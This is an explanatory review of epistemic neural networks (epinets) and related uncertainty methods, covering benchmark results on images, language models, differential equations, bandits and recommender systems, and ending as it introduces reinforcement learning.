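The ImageNet epinet can learn only from what the frozen features contain. Suppose the base network recognises rabbits by their long ears and converts a photograph of a donkey into almost the same features. The learnable part will then give the donkey almost the same correction as a rabbit under each index. If training on thousands of rabbits has made the versions agree on rabbits, they will tend to agree on the donkey too.

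The convolutional prior networks are a partial remedy because they take the pixels as input. The learnable part learns to cancel their output on photographs of rabbits, but the same correction may not cancel it on one of a donkey. Some disagreement could remain, but its size would depend on how the random filters happen to respond to the picture.

Evidence from unfamiliar images suggests that this remedy is not enough. Lu and colleagues tested the epinet on ImageNet-O, whose pictures belong to none of the 1,000 classes, and treated a low top probability as a sign that a picture was unfamiliar. By this measure, the epinet did better than its base network but not much better than random guessing, and its average confidence was nearly the same on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. An averaged prediction can be very confident only if most versions agree, so the epinet's versions must have disagreed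 too little on many of these pictures.

Frozen features cannot be the whole explanation, because an ensemble of up to 30 separately trained ResNet-50 networks, each with its own features, did even worse. Lu and colleagues think the models need a stronger prior to represent the possibility of unfamiliar inputs, for example through training on altered images. Together with Wilson and colleagues' findings on last-layer uncertainty, these results make the restriction look less harmful than the donkey example suggests, but neither study compared epinets attached at different depths.

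Most later designs still use the last hidden layer. The epinet for BERT in *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) does so, and the epinet in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which estimates the value of actions from a fixed set of past data, typically does too. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for models that predict human preferences, describes ensembles of small networks on top of a pretrained language model's final output. The reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* is similar, but its underlying language model continues to train as new preference data arrive. The features can therefore change, and may come to capture distinctions they missed at first.

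For language models, there is some reason to attach the epinet to an earlier layer. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, 2026) builds on findings that signs of a false answer are stronger in a model's intermediate layers than in its last one. The best layer varies between models and tasks, and the paper proposes a rule for choosing it automatically. It studies detectors of false answers, not epinets, but it suggests that the last layer can lose information about what the model does not know.

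Verma, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing LLM Hallucinations using Epistemic Neural Networks*, had already tried an epinet with access to an earlier layer. They froze Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, and gave the epinet its last layer and one earlier layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they used the earlier layer whose implied prediction differed most from the final layer's.

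The large vocabulary was also a problem, because a standard epinet produces one number for every combination of a class (here, a token) and an index entry. With 32,000 possible tokens, ten index entries and 1,024 hidden units, its output layer alone would need about 330 million weights. Verma and colleagues instead passed the epinet's output through Llama 2's own final layer, which converts internal values into token scores, and kept the epinet to at most 40 million parameters.

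The training routine came from the enn library and held all the training examples in memory, which limited the training data to 67,000 tokens. The training loss fell on both random tokens and real text, so an epinet can learn to adjust next-token predictions. But this does not show that the versions disagree in the right places, or that the earlier layer contributed anything.

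## How well the predictions hold up: images, shifted data and language

Only tests on new data can show whether an epinet's versions disagree in the right places. The DeepMind team that introduced the epinet ran the first tests in 2021 and 2022, on artificial problems, photographs and short texts. The epinet did not make their networks better at predicting single labels, but it greatly improved joint predictions of several labels. Outside groups have since tried epinets on sentiment in smaller languages, false answers from a language model and differential equations, with more mixed results.

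### The Neural Testbed

Most photographs come with a single recorded label, so nobody knows how good a prediction could have been. *The Neural Testbed* avoids this by generating its own data. For each problem, the program creates a network with two hidden layers of 50 units and random weights, which sets the true probabilities of two classes for any input. It then draws random inputs and samples a label for each from those probabilities. The method under test trains on some of these examples and then predicts the labels of new inputs.

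The score is the average of

ln( p / p̂ )

where p is the true network's probability for the labels that occurred and p̂ is the model's. Only a model that had identified the true network would score zero, so even the exact posterior has some loss.

The original version uses inputs of two numbers, seven sizes of training set from 1 to 1,000 examples, and three temperatures (0.01, 0.1 and 0.5). A higher temperature makes the labels more random. The researchers tuned every method on these problems and reported the following averages.

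| Method | Accuracy | Loss on one label | Joint loss on ten labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Plain ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Linear hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

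The methods performed almost equally on single labels. The single network's joint loss was about ten times its loss on one label, as expected from a model that multiplies separate predictions. Plain ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop were hardly better, so disagreement among each method's predictions did little to improve joint predictions. Adding prior functions to the ensemble cut its joint loss by a quarter. They helped most with few training examples, and the benefit grew with the number of labels predicted together. Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient descent so that it moves around the posterior, did best but took orders of magnitude more computation.

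The researchers then changed the true network's activation function or width without retuning the methods. Joint scores stayed highly correlated across these variations, while the order of single-label scores sometimes reversed. Unlike single-label scores, joint scores also correlated strongly with regret on bandits built from similar networks.

The testbed is still a favourable case, because the methods train networks similar in shape to the one that generated the data and are never tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) uses the testbed as a sanity check for another approximate Bayesian method and describes the tasks as small-scale and artificial.

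To test the epinet, Osband and colleagues extended the testbed to inputs of 2, 10 or 100 numbers, with 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 training examples per input dimension. They used three noise levels and five random seeds, for a total of 180 problems, and scored the predictions by dyadic sampling. The methods again predicted single labels about equally well. The epinet's joint predictions were much better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model was less than twice the size of one network.

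### ImageNet and CIFAR

On ImageNet, Osband and colleagues compared three ways of enlarging a ResNet-50: training deeper ResNets with up to 200 layers, combining up to 100 separately trained ResNet-50s into ensembles, and attaching an epinet to each of four ResNets.

The epinet barely changed the error rate or the log-loss on single labels. For both measures, a deeper ResNet was the best use of extra parameters, ahead of a larger ensemble.

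The methods ranked differently on joint predictions. Ensembles gained more from extra size than single ResNets did, but the epinet beat the ensemble of 100. That ensemble has about 2.56 billion parameters, while the epinet and its base network together have fewer than two ResNet-50s, which total about 51 million. The team presents the losses mostly in graphs. Verma and colleagues say the epinet cut the ResNet's joint log-loss by more than half.

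The results on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, were similar. The researchers used ResNets with 18 to 110 layers and ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18 networks. The epinet had no particular advantage on single labels but a very large one on joint predictions.

These were plain ensembles, whose members differed in their random starting weights. On the testbed, plain ensembles barely improved on a single network until the researchers added prior functions. The image experiments therefore show that an epinet with prior networks beats a plain ensemble, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from the epinet's design. An ensemble with prior functions would have been a fairer comparison. The copied labels in the image test may also have widened the gap.

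Osband and colleagues also tested four other methods on ImageNet. They tuned each one for joint log-loss while keeping its single-label loss no worse than the published figure.

| Method | How it works | Single labels | Joint predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMO | Trains one network to act as several, with several inputs and outputs | Better than a ResNet | No gain beyond that from better single-label predictions |
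| Dropout | Switches off random units in each of 10 passes | Slightly lower log-loss | Better than a ResNet, worse than an ensemble needing similar computation |
| SNGP | Makes the network more sensitive to distances between inputs and adds an approximate Gaussian process | Clearly lower accuracy | Worse than an ensemble of 10 |
| Heteroscedastic | Adds random noise to the class scores, in amounts that depend on the image | Roughly similar | Close to an ensemble of 100 |

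The heteroscedastic method was still significantly worse than the epinet, but Osband and colleagues point out that it is a special case of the epinet. Its class scores have roughly the form μ(x) + V(x)z, where V(x) is a learned table and z is Gaussian noise. An epinet without a prior network has the same form if its table does not depend on the index. On this test, adding a simple learned spread to the class scores helped nearly as much as adding 99 networks.

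This success is surprising because the method's designers meant it to represent noisy labels, a source of aleatoric uncertainty. In a joint prediction, however, the same draw of z applies to every image in the batch, so the noise acts like an epistemic index. With copied labels, this would improve the score even where the labels really are noisy. This is another reason to be cautious about treating the ImageNet scores as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in particular.

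### Altered and unfamiliar photographs

Lu and colleagues, from the same team, tested the trained ImageNet models on three harder collections without retraining them.

ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. The epinet's accuracy was below 10%, about the same as its base network's. The epinet slightly reduced the log-loss on single labels, but using a larger ResNet reduced it about as much. The models' average confidence was only between 34% and 42%, and each gave a wrong label with over 95% confidence on fewer than 5% of the pictures. Enlarging the ensemble did not raise accuracy, perhaps because all its members were the same type of network that was used to select the pictures.

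ImageNet-C applies 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ordinary test images. All the models became less confident as the corruption worsened. The epinet's confidence matched its accuracy slightly better than the base network's did, but its error rate was about the same and its single-label log-loss was no better.

The epinet did little better than random guessing on ImageNet-O, while the plain ResNets and the ensembles were more confident on the unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones.

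The epinet still had a far lower joint log-loss than the other models on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. This can happen even when accuracy is so low. Suppose a batch contains five copies each of two photographs, and a model gives the right class of each photograph a probability of 0.05.

- If the probability is 0.05 under every index, the joint loss is 10 × 3.0, or about 30.
- If the right class gets a probability of 1 under 5% of indices and 0 under the rest, independently for each photograph, the joint loss is 2 × 3.0, or about 6.

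The two models are equally accurate and have the same loss on single labels. The second would learn more from the correct label, which is useful to a system that can ask for labels but not to someone who needs the right answer immediately. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets may be a useful tool but are far from a complete solution to shifted data.

### Choosing which examples to label

If an epinet mainly shows what the network would learn from a label, it should be good at choosing which examples to label. In 2022 Osband and colleagues tested this with BERT on eight classification tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

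At each training step, the program drew 40 candidate examples, ranked them by uncertainty, obtained labels for the top four and trained on those. One ranking used the entropy of the average prediction. Another used the variance across indices,

Σ_c E_z [ ( p(c | x, z) − p(c | x) )² ]

where c runs over the classes and p(c | x) is the average over indices. Both the ambiguous drawing and the unfamiliar one have an entropy of 0.69. The variance is 0 for the ambiguous drawing and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one, if half of the indices give "rabbit" a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0. Only the variance therefore tells the program which drawing is worth labelling.

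As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned BERT on random subsets of the data. They tuned the settings separately for each subset size and chose the best stopping point in hindsight, which gave this baseline an advantage. Averaged over the tasks, the program with an epinet still needed only half the labels to match BERT trained on all the data. Ranking by mutual information worked as well as ranking by variance.

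Further runs on MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, show that the epinet helped by choosing better examples, not by making the network itself a better classifier. An ordinary BERT that ranked examples by entropy stopped improving before it reached the comparison level. A BERT with an epinet, tuned the same way as the comparison model but trained on randomly chosen examples, performed no better than ordinary BERT. An ensemble and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed, but the epinet did better than either on MNLI.

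The method saves labels rather than computation, because the program runs 40 examples through BERT for every four it trains on. That is worthwhile if people have to write the labels. The experiment used only three random seeds per task, and BERT was already small by the standards of 2022. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the result.

### Independent tests on language

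In *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages*, Kubík, Šuppa and Takáč of Comenius University in Bratislava tried a similar approach on BERT models that classified the sentiment of texts in Slovak, Maltese, Icelandic and Turkish. They combined uncertainty rankings with grouping similar texts and varying how many examples the program selected in each round. They measured performance by F1 score, which penalises both missed and false classifications and has a maximum of 100.

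The best combination raised the score from 82.08 to 86.10 in Maltese, from 77.89 to 80.06 in Icelandic and from 91.06 to 92.16 in Turkish. The smaller gain in Slovak was not statistically significant. But the epinet seems to have contributed little. In the Turkish model, adding only an epinet to ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 0.08, to 91.14, while only grouping similar texts raised it to 91.85. The uncertainty rankings also performed almost equally well.

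This is weaker evidence against the earlier result than it appears. The Turkish experiment with an epinet ranked examples by entropy, which ignores differences between indices. A separate experiment used mutual information, but on a BERT without an epinet. Neither combined an epinet with a ranking that uses its index, the combination that produced the gain in the 2022 experiments. Each figure is also an average of only three runs, so a difference of 0.08 in either direction means very little.

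The Llama 2 epinet that Verma and colleagues built at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2023 had a clearer negative result. They wanted it to reduce hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, and combined it with DoLa, a technique that favours words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. They tested the models on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. The scores below are the fraction of questions the models answered correctly on two multiple-choice versions of the test.

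| Model | One correct option | Several correct options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.285 | 0.434 |
| Llama 2 with DoLa | 0.312 | 0.621 |
| With DoLa and an epinet, after 1 pass over the training data | 0.313 | 0.611 |
| After 50 passes | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| After 100 passes | 0.273 | 0.385 |

The epinet made almost no difference at first, but by the end of training it had made the model worse than plain Llama 2 on both versions. Verma and colleagues blame overfitting, since their training text came from only 600 samples. This is plausible because the scores fell as training continued.

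Even a well-trained epinet might not have helped, because the test counted how often the model picked a true answer, and epinets had not improved single predictions on images either. The experiment did not measure whether the epinet's versions disagreed more on questions that the model got wrong. Checking this would have been a better use of the epinet, because the model could decline to answer such questions if the disagreement revealed them.

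### Newer methods for language models

Recent work on language models often measures disagreement within an ensemble built with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the large model unchanged and adds a small correction to its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the original. The ensemble members share one large model, and each has its own trained set of corrections.

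*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) uses such an ensemble to find where in a text its members disagree about the next token. It calculates the mutual information at each token and averages the highest 7% of values, so that the many routine tokens don't hide a few uncertain ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a LoRA ensemble to select training examples, much as the BERT experiments used an epinet. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead learns a distribution over the corrections. It takes about 1.23 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA and needs 0.3% more memory.

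A LoRA correction changes the calculation inside the model, so it can alter the features that an epinet takes as given. However, each member of a LoRA ensemble needs its own pass through the large model, while an epinet needs only one pass for all its indices. It is unclear which method gives better uncertainty estimates. *Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) lists the epinet among rival methods, but there seems to be no published comparison of an epinet and a LoRA ensemble on the same large language model.

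*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) identifies two problems for methods of this kind. First, some of a model's error comes from the model being too small to represent the right answer. All members of the ensemble share this limit, so their disagreement does not reveal it. Second, disagreement shrinks, following a power law, as the members share more of their training before they separate. The paper applies the second finding to LoRA ensembles and to methods that estimate uncertainty around a single trained solution.

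An epinet on a frozen model shares all of the base network's training, so it probably has the same problem. Its prior network adds disagreement from another source, which might make up for some of the loss. But this random disagreement is useful only if it is large on the right inputs, and the ImageNet-O results suggest that it often isn't. The same paper gives more reason for optimism about full ensembles. As models grow, the error from limited size falls faster than disagreement, so ensembles capture a growing share of the epistemic uncertainty.

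### Differential equations

Outside language, Nair, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *E-PINNs*, attached epinets to physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by fitting measurements and keeping the error in the equation small. They compared the epinet with dropout and with a Bayesian version that samples the network's parameters. *Evidential Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same abbreviation for a different method.

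All three methods were tested on a simple curve and three one-dimensional equations. Each method produced a band around its prediction that was meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. A good band is narrow but still meets this target.

| Problem and noise level | Bayesian: width | Bayesian: coverage | Epinet: width | Epinet: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve, 0.3 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.71 | 100% |
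| Curve, 0.5 | 1.16 | 86% | 1.19 | 100% |
| Poisson equation, 0.01 | 0.81 | 100% | 0.47 | 91% |
| Poisson equation, 0.1 | 1.52 | 100% | 0.72 | 100% |
| Flow through a porous material, 0.01 | 0.11 | 100% | 0.47 | 100% |
| Flow through a porous material, 0.1 | 0.24 | 91% | 0.76 | 100% |
| Nonlinear Poisson equation, 0.01 | 0.78 | 100% | 0.38 | 100% |
| Nonlinear Poisson equation, 0.1 | 0.17 | 54% | 0.73 | 100% |

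The epinet was more dependable than the Bayesian method, whose coverage fell to 54% in one case. It also made predictions five to six times as fast. But it covered every true value in seven of the eight cases, which suggests that its bands were usually wider than necessary. For the porous material at low noise, the Bayesian band also covered every true value and was less than a quarter as wide as the epinet's.

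The comparison with dropout was closer than the researchers' summary suggests. Dropout was about as fast as the epinet. In the noisier cases of the porous material and the nonlinear equation, dropout at a rate of 2% gave slightly narrower bands than the epinet, with the same full coverage. But only the epinet's bands widened as the measurements became noisier.

This widening may not reflect a posterior. The published algorithm draws fresh noise for the measurements at every training step, and such noise tends to average out unless it is fixed for each data point and index (see the section on training). The wider bands may therefore be partly due to noise making the training less complete.

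The problems were also very small. The base network and the epinet each had two layers of 32 units, so this epinet was not a small addition to a large network. On another equation, Nair and colleagues found that 16 units per layer were enough, and that training the epinet after the base network gave slightly wider bands than training them together (0.26 compared with 0.21). None of these tests scored joint predictions, where the original team had found the epinet's main advantage.

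## Exploration in bandit problems and recommendation

Good joint predictions are most useful to a program that chooses its own data, such as a website that learns what people like from how they respond to the videos it shows them. For exact Thompson sampling, the program would have to draw a network from an intractable posterior before every choice, but with a hypermodel or an epinet it only has to draw a new index.

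### Thompson sampling with an index

Each decision takes five steps:

1. Draw an index z from the reference distribution.
2. Compute the predicted reward f(x, z) for every available action x, using the same z.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction.
4. Observe the reward and store it with the action.
5. Train for one or more gradient steps on a sample of the stored data.

In the bandit described earlier, every arm but one pays out half the time, and the remaining arm pays either always or never. A good ENN predicts 0.5 for the ordinary arms under every index. For the unknown arm, it might predict 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. The program then tries this arm with probability 0.5 at each step, and one pull reveals whether it always or never pays. If the arm always pays, the program makes one other pull on average before trying it, which adds 0.5 to the regret. If the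 arm never pays, trying it once also adds 0.5. The expected regret is therefore 0.5, however many arms there are. If the predictions did not vary with the index, every arm would have the same score and the program would have to pick at random. With 1,000 arms, its expected regret would be 250.

The program has to use the same index for all actions because their rewards may be related. Suppose 100 new films are so alike that the predicted rating of each is 3 + z, while a familiar film has a rating of 4. With one shared index, the program shows a new film only when z is above 1, which happens 16% of the time. If the program used a separate index for each film, at least one of the 100 would almost always score above 4, so it would show a new film nearly every time.

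### Information-directed sampling

Thompson sampling only takes actions that are best under some plausible model, so it never takes an action known not to be the best, even if the result would be very informative. Information-directed sampling can take such actions because it also accounts for the information gained.

In the version that Dwaracherla and colleagues tested, the program draws many indices before each decision. It first estimates the regret of each action x, which is how far x falls short of the best action on average:

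r(x) = average over z of [ max f(x′, z) − f(x, z) ]

where the maximum is over all actions x′. The program then groups the indices by which action is best under them. Let p(a) be the share of indices under which action a is best, m(x) the average predicted reward of x over all indices, and mₐ(x) its average over the indices in group a. The information value of x is

v(x) = Σₐ p(a) ( mₐ(x) − m(x) )²

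This variance is large if the reward of x depends strongly on which action is best, so that observing the reward would help to identify that action. Finally, the program chooses the probabilities π(x) that minimise

( Σ π(x) r(x) )² / Σ π(x) v(x)

and draws its action from them. It never needs to mix more than two actions to reach the minimum.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared this method with Thompson sampling on a search problem in which the program has to find the one correct candidate among 200. Testing a single candidate gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The program can also test a group of candidates, formed by repeatedly halving the list, and it earns 0.5 if the group contains the correct one. A group test is never the best action, since testing the correct candidate alone earns twice as much. Thompson sampling therefore tests the candidates one by one.

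The formulas give a different answer. A group of 100 has a 0.5 chance of containing the correct candidate. Its reward is 0.5 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so its average reward is 0.25 and its regret is 0.75. Both possible rewards are 0.25 away from the average, so the variance is 0.0625. At the start, the options compare as follows.

| Test | Regret r | Variance v | Ratio r²/v |
|---|---|---|---|
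| One candidate | 0.995 | 0.005 | 199 |
| Group of 50 | 0.875 | 0.047 | 16.3 |
| Group of 100 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 9 |

With n candidates left, testing one has a ratio of n − 1, while testing half of them always has a ratio of 9. The program therefore keeps halving the list until about ten candidates remain, then tests them individually. Without noise, its total regret would be about 6, versus about 100 for Thompson sampling. In the experiment, every reward also contained Gaussian noise with variance 1, so a single test revealed little. Information-directed sampling still had far lower average regret than Thompson sampling over 500 simulations.

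The program drew 500 indices for each decision, or 2.5 per candidate on average. An ensemble of ten particles would have been too small. If each particle represented one candidate drawn at random, the ensemble would include the correct one only about 5% of the time. With only ten possibilities represented, testing one candidate would also have a ratio of 9, so the method would not favor group tests.

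Information-directed sampling takes more computation than Thompson sampling. With 398 possible tests and 500 indices, it requires 199,000 predictions per decision, compared with 398 for Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues also designed the hypermodel for this problem. It has one index number per candidate and gives nearly all the weight to the candidate whose number is furthest from zero, unless training has ruled that candidate out. The experiment shows how much information-directed sampling can gain on a suitable problem, but not how common such problems are in practice.

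### Joint predictions and regret

DeepMind's *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* tests whether better joint predictions lead to better decisions. Its bandit has 1,000 actions, each a list of 100 random numbers. A random network of the kind used in the Neural Testbed determines the probability that an action gives a reward of 1 rather than 0. The paper compares a single network, a plain ensemble, dropout, a linear hypermodel, an ensemble with prior functions and an epinet. Each program makes 50,000 choices, with one gradient step after each, and the paper averages the results over 30 random seeds.

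The epinet had the lowest regret at every stage. It did better than the large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation.

The team then compared regret with the methods' scores on the Neural Testbed. The quality of joint predictions correlated with bandit performance at 0.73 (uncertainty range 0.65 to 0.81). For single-label predictions, the correlation was −0.01 (−0.23 to 0.21).

The testbed and bandit results support using joint predictions to screen methods, but the evidence is narrower than it appears in the figures. The data points are repeated runs of only six methods, and the same kind of random network generated both the testbed and the bandit problems. After tuning, most of the methods also had nearly the same single-label scores, so any correlation between those scores and bandit performance would have been hard to detect. A method with much worse single-label predictions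 would probably make worse decisions.

### Ensemble++

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, propose a simpler alternative to the epinet. A shared network turns the input into features φ(x), and the prediction is

f(x, z) = φ(x) · ( b + Σₘ zₘ (θₘ + pₘ) )

Here b gives the average prediction, and each of the M numbers in the index multiplies a learned vector θₘ plus a fixed random vector pₘ, which acts as a prior function. An ordinary ensemble picks one member at a time, but Ensemble++ adds all M vectors with random weights, so even a small M gives an unlimited number of different predictions. This is a linear hypermodel restricted to the last layer, much like the one the same group used for reinforcement learning.

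The training loss is less familiar. The program stores a random vector c with each observation, as in the method described earlier, but it trains only on indices that have a single non-zero number. For each m, it uses the index eₘ, which has a 1 in position m, and its opposite, −eₘ. The loss for one observation is

( y + cₘ − f(x, eₘ) )² + ( y − cₘ − f(x, −eₘ) )²

If u = y − φ(x)·b is the error of the average prediction and v = cₘ − φ(x)·(θₘ + pₘ) is the error in matching the noise, then the loss is (u + v)² + (u − v)² = 2u² + 2v². For example, both expressions equal 0.1 when u = 0.2 and v = 0.1.

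With this symmetrised loss, the vector b learns from the rewards, while the vectors θₘ learn only to reproduce the stored noise. Training θₘ without the rewards is correct for a linear model with known noise, because the spread of the posterior then depends on which inputs the program has tried, not on the rewards it received. A stop-gradient keeps the noise from influencing the shared features. For yes-or-no outcomes, Li and colleagues use the usual classification loss, for which the terms do not cancel exactly.

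For linear bandits, M provably needs to grow only in proportion to the number of features and the logarithm of the number of decisions. In simulations with 50 features and 10,000 actions, eight vectors were enough to nearly match exact Thompson sampling. The required number grew with the number of features but hardly changed with the number of actions.

Li and colleagues then tested Ensemble++ on nonlinear problems against an epinet and an ensemble with prior functions.

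| Bandit | How the rewards work | Result reported for Ensemble++ |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | A random quadratic function of 100 features, plus noise | Regret levelled off, while both rivals had linear regret |
| Neural | A random two-layer network sets the probability of a reward | Lower regret than both rivals |
| Shuttle | 1 for assigning a record to the right class, 0 otherwise | Lower regret than both rivals |
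| Hate speech | 1 for publishing a harmless post, −0.5 for publishing a hateful one, 0.5 for blocking any post | 5% more accurate than the ensemble; no test of the epinet |

Linear regret means that a program loses about as much per decision at the end as at the beginning, so it has stopped improving.

The hate-speech task uses about 135,000 posts, with features taken from the language model GPT-2. Publishing a post has a higher expected reward than blocking it only if the post has more than a two-thirds chance of being harmless. Blocking always gives a reward of 0.5, so the program gets no information about whether the post was harmless. If a program without exploration wrongly starts to block some kind of harmless post, it may never get the data it needs to correct the mistake.

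Li and colleagues left the epinet out of this task because their version needs the raw input, which is hard to supply with a language model. However, the epinet that Osband and colleagues attached to BERT in 2022 did not need the raw input, since it used only the features from the last hidden layer.

The failure of both rivals on the quadratic bandit is weak evidence against them, because researchers testing their own method seldom tune its competitors as carefully. Li and colleagues gave the rivals the same learning rate, batch size and prior scale as Ensemble++, although the best values may differ between designs. They also chose the distributions for Ensemble++'s random vectors after trying the options on the quadratic bandit. A poor prior scale alone could greatly increase regret. In bandit tests of a linear hypermodel, Dwaracherla and colleagues found that a very small prior scale caused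 huge regret by suppressing exploration, while a very large one added only some. Results on DeepMind's neural bandit call for the same caution, because the team that invented the epinet also tuned the ensembles.

Comparisons between versions of Ensemble++ are more convincing because they change one thing at a time. On linear bandits, Li and colleagues kept the training the same and varied only how the program drew its index. Gaussian indices, which combine all the vectors, gave much lower regret than indices that select a single vector, especially when M was 2 or 4. In another test, the program stored far fewer observations than the run's 100,000 decisions, and regret rose only slightly. The program can therefore discard old data and keep its storage fixed.

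### Recommending news and videos

Recommendation is a contextual bandit problem, in which the best action depends on the user and the system observes responses only to the items it shows. *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2023) adapts the epinet to this problem. Its network, Epistemic Neural Recommendation (ENR), computes one list of features for the user and one for the item, then multiplies them entry by entry to represent how well the two match. The epinet takes the two lists and their product as input. A standard epinet would instead use the last hidden layer, which may already have lost much of the information about the user and the item.

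The tests used existing records of what people liked. MIND records which news articles Microsoft showed to a million users and which ones they clicked. At each step, the program picked one of the articles that a user had seen, so the log contained the true response. KuaiRec, from a Chinese video app, covers 99.6% of the possible pairings of 1,411 users with 3,327 videos, so the response to almost any recommendation is known. The table shows the best result for each exploration method across several network designs.

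| Method | MIND click rate, while learning | MIND click rate, held out | KuaiRec rating, while learning | KuaiRec rating, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.182 | 0.178 | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.209 | 0.206 | 2.55 | 2.47 |
| Standard epinet | 0.219 | 0.214 | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| ENR | 0.228 | 0.220 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

Zhu and Van Roy report that ENR beat the best method without an epinet by at least 9% on MIND and 6% on KuaiRec. The MIND figure was measured during learning, whereas the KuaiRec figure comes from the held-out test. During learning on KuaiRec, ENR was less than 3% better than the ensemble.

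ENR also learned from fewer interactions. On MIND, it needed 62,000 interactions to reach a click rate of 0.2, compared with 142,000 for the ensemble and 145,000 for the standard epinet. Since the standard epinet needed no fewer interactions than the ensemble, most of ENR's advantage on this measure probably came from its better features. Zhu and Van Roy did not check this by testing the same features with an ensemble or without an index.

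The reduction in computation is clearer. Each round of training on MIND took 0.18 seconds for ENR and over 0.9 seconds for ensembles of similar networks, while the time to choose an article was about the same. The full versions of some other neural bandit methods require inverting a matrix with one row for every network parameter. For the MIND network, that matrix would take up about 7.5 terabytes, so the two researchers could test only simplified versions.

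### A live test on Facebook Reels

Logged data can't show how a recommendation system would perform in regular use, where its choices change what it learns next. In *Epinet for Content Cold Start*, Jeon, Lyu and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first test of an epinet in a live recommendation system. The test ran for five days on Reels, Facebook's short-video service, with about 12 million users in each of two groups.

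The test concerned new videos, which a system without exploration may never show if its first estimate is too low. Feedback on them is sparse, as only about 1% of recommendations lead to a like. One network described the user and another described the video, each with lists of 128 numbers. A third network with an epinet combined these lists to predict whether the user would watch enough of the video. For each request, the program drew a single index of five numbers, used it to score the candidate videos and proposed those with the highest scores. A separate ranking system then chose which videos users would see from these proposals and those from other sources.

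New videos proposed by the epinet system received 17% more total impressions than those in the control group, with the largest increases for videos that few people had seen. Users also liked the videos more often per impression, again mainly those with few earlier views, and were more likely to watch them to the end. The improvement in the watch score, the only measure the epinet was trained to predict, was less clear.

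These results show that an epinet can run in a very large live system without making recommendations worse, but not that the index caused the improvement. The control system compared users and videos with a simple product of their lists and had no further network to combine them, so the additional network could have improved the recommendations even without exploration. A third group with the index set to zero, which removes the epinet's corrections, could have tested this.

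The systems' shared training data is another reason for doubt. Exploration should improve recommendations later, when a system learns from the responses it has collected. But both systems retrained every hour on data pooled from many sources, and the epinet system contributed only a tiny fraction of it. Jeon and colleagues argue that the two groups of users differed enough for each system to learn mainly from its own group. If they are wrong, the better recommendations must have come largely from something other than the data the epinet collected.

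### When feedback comes late

All these programs learn from the response to a single recommendation. Sometimes the response comes only after several recommendations, as when a person rates a news service after using it for a week. Zhu and Van Roy (2023), in *Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems*, describe a user who gives positive feedback only after ten suitable recommendations in a row. If there are two kinds of content and the program chooses between them at random each time, it has a one in 1,024 chance of receiving that feedback. Drawing a new index for every recommendation can be just as bad.

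The solution is to draw one index when a user arrives and keep it until the user leaves, so the program follows one plausible model for the whole visit. If half the indices lead the program to recommend the right kind of content throughout, it succeeds within about two visits on average.

Zhu and Van Roy tested this approach in a simulator built from data on the shopping site Taobao. When the same index was kept for the whole visit, the average reward per visit was 16.6 with an epinet and 11.5 with an ensemble of ten networks. The best method that explored one step at a time averaged 9.4. For users who did not appear in training, the averages were 13.8, 9.8 and 8.8, respectively. The epinet also did best in a simulator that recommends several items at once, although its lead over the ensemble on new users was within the margin of error.

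The epinet did well even though its noisy targets could not create any variation between indices. The program added one random number to each stored reward and used that number for every index, whereas each ensemble member had its own noise. The variation between indices must therefore have come mainly from the prior network.

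## Exploration over many steps in reinforcement learning

Recommending items to the visitor who gives feedback only after ten suitable recommendations is a simple case of reinforcement learning, in which a program takes many actions in a row and each action affects the situation it faces next. Researchers call each situation a state and a complete run an episode. The program has to judge an action by the states it leads to as well as by its immediate reward.

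The action-value function, Q(s, a), covers both. It is the total reward that a program can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible until the end of the episode:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, often 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. A program with the exact Q function would only need to take the action with the highest value in each state.

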